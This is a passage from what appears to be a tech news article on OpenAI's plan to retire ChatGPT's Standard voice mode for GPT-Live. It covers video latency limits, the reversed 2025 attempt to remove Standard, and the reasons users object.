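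The likely obstacle is that GPT-Live, at least in the API, depends on the background model to describe pictures. That works for a photograph, which looks the same a few seconds later. With live video, the user might point the camera at a valve, ask "This one?", and then move to the next. If the description takes three seconds to come back, GPT-Live may say "yes" when the camera is already on the wrong valve. GPT-4o, the model behind the original Advanced Voice Mode, was a single network that could take in the picture and answer aloud.

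The app will therefore keep two very different voice modes. A subscriber can describe a leaking tap to GPT-Live, but has to switch back to Advanced, which is turn-based, to show it the leak. Users who are used to pausing mid-sentence with GPT-Live will find that Advanced starts answering when they pause.

### The second attempt to retire Standard

OpenAI had tried to remove Standard once before. According to Internetua, it planned in August 2025 to switch the mode off on September 9, but dropped the plan on September 10 after many complaints. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said at the time that Standard was special to many people and that OpenAI wanted to get the transition right.

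Users also protested the new plan, and TechRadar described them as "furious". But the practical case for keeping Standard is weaker than it was in 2025, when switching to Advanced meant giving up OpenAI's latest text models. GPT-Live can delegate to a current text model.

Unlike GPT-Live, Standard is designed to read out the text model's reply as written, so someone who asks for a detailed explanation hears all of it rather than a shorter paraphrase. People who listen to long answers as they would to a podcast have a good reason to prefer Standard. OpenAI seems to know this, because it promises to give GPT-Live more depth over time, along with more coherent and personal conversations. It has set a date for removing Standard but not for these improvements.

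Other objections are harder to resolve with a better model. Someone who has talked to the same voice for two years may want to keep it, but OpenAI "remastered" all nine voices for GPT-Live. Users who dislike GPT-Live's laughs and murmurs can ask it to be more restrained, but they didn't have to ask Standard, because it couldn't make those sounds.

In 2025, OpenAI reversed its decision only after the deadline had passed. On November 30, 2026, 日本時事新聞 was still reporting the date as December 11.
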